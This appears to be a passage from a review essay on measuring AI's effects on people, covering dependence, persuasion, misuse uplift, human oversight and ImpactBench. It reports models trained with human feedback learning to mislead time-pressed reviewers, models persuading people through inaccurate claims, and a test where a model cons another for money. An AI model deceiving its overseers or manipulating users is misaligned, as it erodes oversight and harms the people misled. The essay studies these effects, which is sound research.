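Two newer studies lasted about a year but did not randomly assign people to use AI. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again later. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people. These associations were weak, and the follow-up measured use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn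 first and then turned to the chatbot.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) re-contacted 114 people from a five-week experiment that had found no increase in dependence. It asked them about problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life. People with stronger motives for using AI were more likely to report it a year later. What they used AI for, especially managing their feelings, explained more of this link than how often they used it. A company that monitors only hours of use could therefore miss some people at risk.

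There is also evidence of benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, daily texting with a human peer worked better than texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

After its trial, OpenAI introduced a static test of emotional reliance in its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Language models grade the tested model's replies in a set of test conversations. A test like this can show whether a model encourages a lonely user to call a friend, but it can't show whether the user makes the call.

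### Persuasion

In MakeMePay, an automated test that OpenAI has used, one language model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another. The test is easy to repeat, but models and people may fall for different tricks. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic had models rate how persuasive arguments were. The ratings did not correlate well with how much the arguments changed people's minds.

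The largest study with people is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute. Nearly 77,000 people took part in three experiments, which covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Most of them talked with a model set up to persuade them, and the researchers measured how much their opinions changed.

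Hackenburg and colleagues found that special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A test of truthfulness could have detected the errors, but showing that inaccuracy rose with persuasiveness required an experiment with people.

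Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that tailoring mattered more in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Their 900 participants debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Hackenburg's result is probably the better guide to politics because it covers far more people, issues and models.

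Both studies used people who had agreed to take part and had a reason to read to the end. Outside an experiment, people could stop reading, and they would also hear opposing arguments. A change of opinion measured in a survey may also fade before an election. The results are therefore more useful for comparing methods of persuasion than for predicting votes.

Researchers studied AI persuasion with human participants early on, helped by psychologists' long experience of measuring changes in attitude. By early 2023 they were testing how GPT-3's political messages affected readers. This research did not necessarily lead companies to give persuasion more weight. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks that it tracks before releasing a model, and said it would address the problem through its usage policies and other means.

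### Misuse by novices

Static tests of misuse measure what a model knows and whether it will share it. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 benchmark of practical laboratory knowledge, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. These scores do not show that a person using o3 would outperform an expert.

Uplift studies can test that conclusion if the comparison group has the internet and other ordinary resources. In one that OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists and 50 students planned harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. In a planning exercise that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, people with the model averaged 63% and those without it averaged 25%,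 but each group had only about eight to ten people.

Even with a good written plan, an experiment can fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory over eight weeks, some with AI and others with just the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core series of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, but the data were compatible with any multiplier from 0.74 to 2.6.

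This study is the best evidence that high scores on knowledge tests overstated what novices could do with the models of mid-2025. It doesn't show that today's models are equally harmless, because they are much stronger and because even a large effect on completion would have been hard to detect when so few participants finished the full series.

Michelle Vaccaro, who led the meta-analysis of human–AI teams, wants to make such trials routine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines "harmful capability uplift" as the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives someone, beyond what conventional tools already provide. It criticises existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare.

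Their proposal has three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on its answer. The main measure is a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift ratio | Extra successes per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 60 |
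| 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| 0% | 1% | Infinite | 1 |

As the table shows, ranking dangers by the ratio can give a different order from ranking them by the number of additional people who succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that a model has made possible something that wasn't before. This is sensible in principle, but a small study can produce an infinite ratio by chance. If 2% of people can do a task unaided, a control group of 50 will contain no successes about 36% of the time. Evaluators would do better to report both success rates with the ratio.

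Vaccaro and colleagues also want larger samples than psychologists usually require, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Since nobody can run a trial for every new model, they suggest using past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running new trials only to check those predictions and to examine worrying cases. This would establish a tested connection between benchmark scores and what people achieve, which benchmarks usually lack, but so far there are too few comparable trials to do it.

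Companies sometimes act without waiting for a trial. OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to GPT-5's reasoning model as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

Studies with people sometimes come before benchmarks. In research on misuse, OpenAI's 2024 trial appeared about five weeks before WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

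### People who are supposed to catch mistakes

Many plans for using AI safely rely on a person to check its work. Static tests can measure a model's error rate and calibration, but not whether the person will notice an error.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why it is difficult for people to supervise automated systems. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever they could not automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people find it very hard to stay alert for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, and their skills fade without practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

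A reviewer may catch a smaller share of an AI system's mistakes as the system improves. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches half of them, leaving 50. An improved system makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases, but the reviewer has grown used to approving its work and catches 2, leaving 8. That is fewer than before, but a safety plan that assumed the reviewer would still catch half would predict only 5. The difference matters if any one mistake could be catastrophic.

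Experiments with doctors support parts of Bainbridge's argument. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A hospital could not assume that either group would reliably correct the system's mistakes.

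Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors at four Polish centres became less skilled at colonoscopy after working with AI. After the centres introduced an AI system, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop.

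Training can also make the reviewers' task harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with feedback that rewarded answers people would approve of. The models became more convincing but not more accurate, so a benchmark score would have stayed about the same. But reviewers with limited time accepted wrong answers more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 points on programming problems.

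People may dislike some remedies that work. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting advice, for example by having them make their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that helped most. As with GPT-4o, a company that relied on users' approval to choose a version would have picked the wrong one.

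Research on risks that depend on how people respond to AI is older than modern machine learning, but most of it comes from human factors, medicine and human-computer interaction (HCI). AI safety researchers can draw on four decades of experiments to study whether human oversight works, though few of those experiments involved a system that could argue with its users.

### ImpactBench as a substitute for trials

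ImpactBench, released in October 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to benchmark AI's effects on people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues drew 809 metrics from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks. For each metric, a simulated teenager or adult talks to the model for up to six turns and tries to provoke a failure, for instance by demanding a finished essay.

The ten models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided the harmful behaviour in only 16.3% of conversations and often failed because they did the user's thinking for them. A public website presents the results as letter grades in a format like a nutrition label.

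Nobody has yet checked these scores against what happens to real users, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge. They call the scores "behavioral proxies" and describe linking them to users' outcomes as the essential next step. They did check whether the simulated users seemed realistic and whether experts agreed with the automated judge. The experts also assessed whether the example conversations tested what they were meant to. They approved in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in ten and disapproved in three.

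Kirk's trial suggests why it matters that nobody has checked whether ImpactBench scores predict effects on people. A metric that penalises emotional warmth would probably score the warmest of the trial's five versions worst, but the moderately warm version created the most attachment. Researchers could run all five versions through ImpactBench and compare the scores with the attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured. This would need no new participants, but it would test only one of the benchmark's topics.

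Four of the team's members also worked on the trial with OpenAI, so the team is well placed to randomly assign people to a high-scoring or a low-scoring model for a month and compare the two groups. Until someone runs such a study, a parent who reads a B− on the label knows how a model treated a simulated teenager, which is useful but may not predict how the model will affect a real one.

### How uneven the neglect is

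These studies suggest that AI safety researchers do pay attention to people. OpenAI helped run the trial on dependence, Anthropic has run uplift studies, and researchers at a British government institute worked on the large experiments on persuasion and attachment. Academics led most of the rest. Several teams also combined benchmarks with studies of people, as Cheng and colleagues did when they scored 11 models and then tested how flattery affects people.

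Researchers studied persuasion and misuse with human participants early on, but did not study sycophancy and dependence this way until hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. The selection hypothesis doesn't explain this difference well, because misuse was tested with participants even though it is easy to score without them. Fear of malicious users is a better explanation. Governments and companies were already worried about propaganda and biological weapons, and the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release in April 2025 mostly concerned people who meant harm. Practical reasons also contributed, since an experiment on persuasion can take minutes, while dependence develops over weeks or months.

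A company can also study how people respond to its models without using the results to decide on a release. Anthropic based its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards partly on a small uplift study. OpenAI had staff studying emotional reliance when it updated GPT-4o, but their work was not yet part of its process for approving releases.
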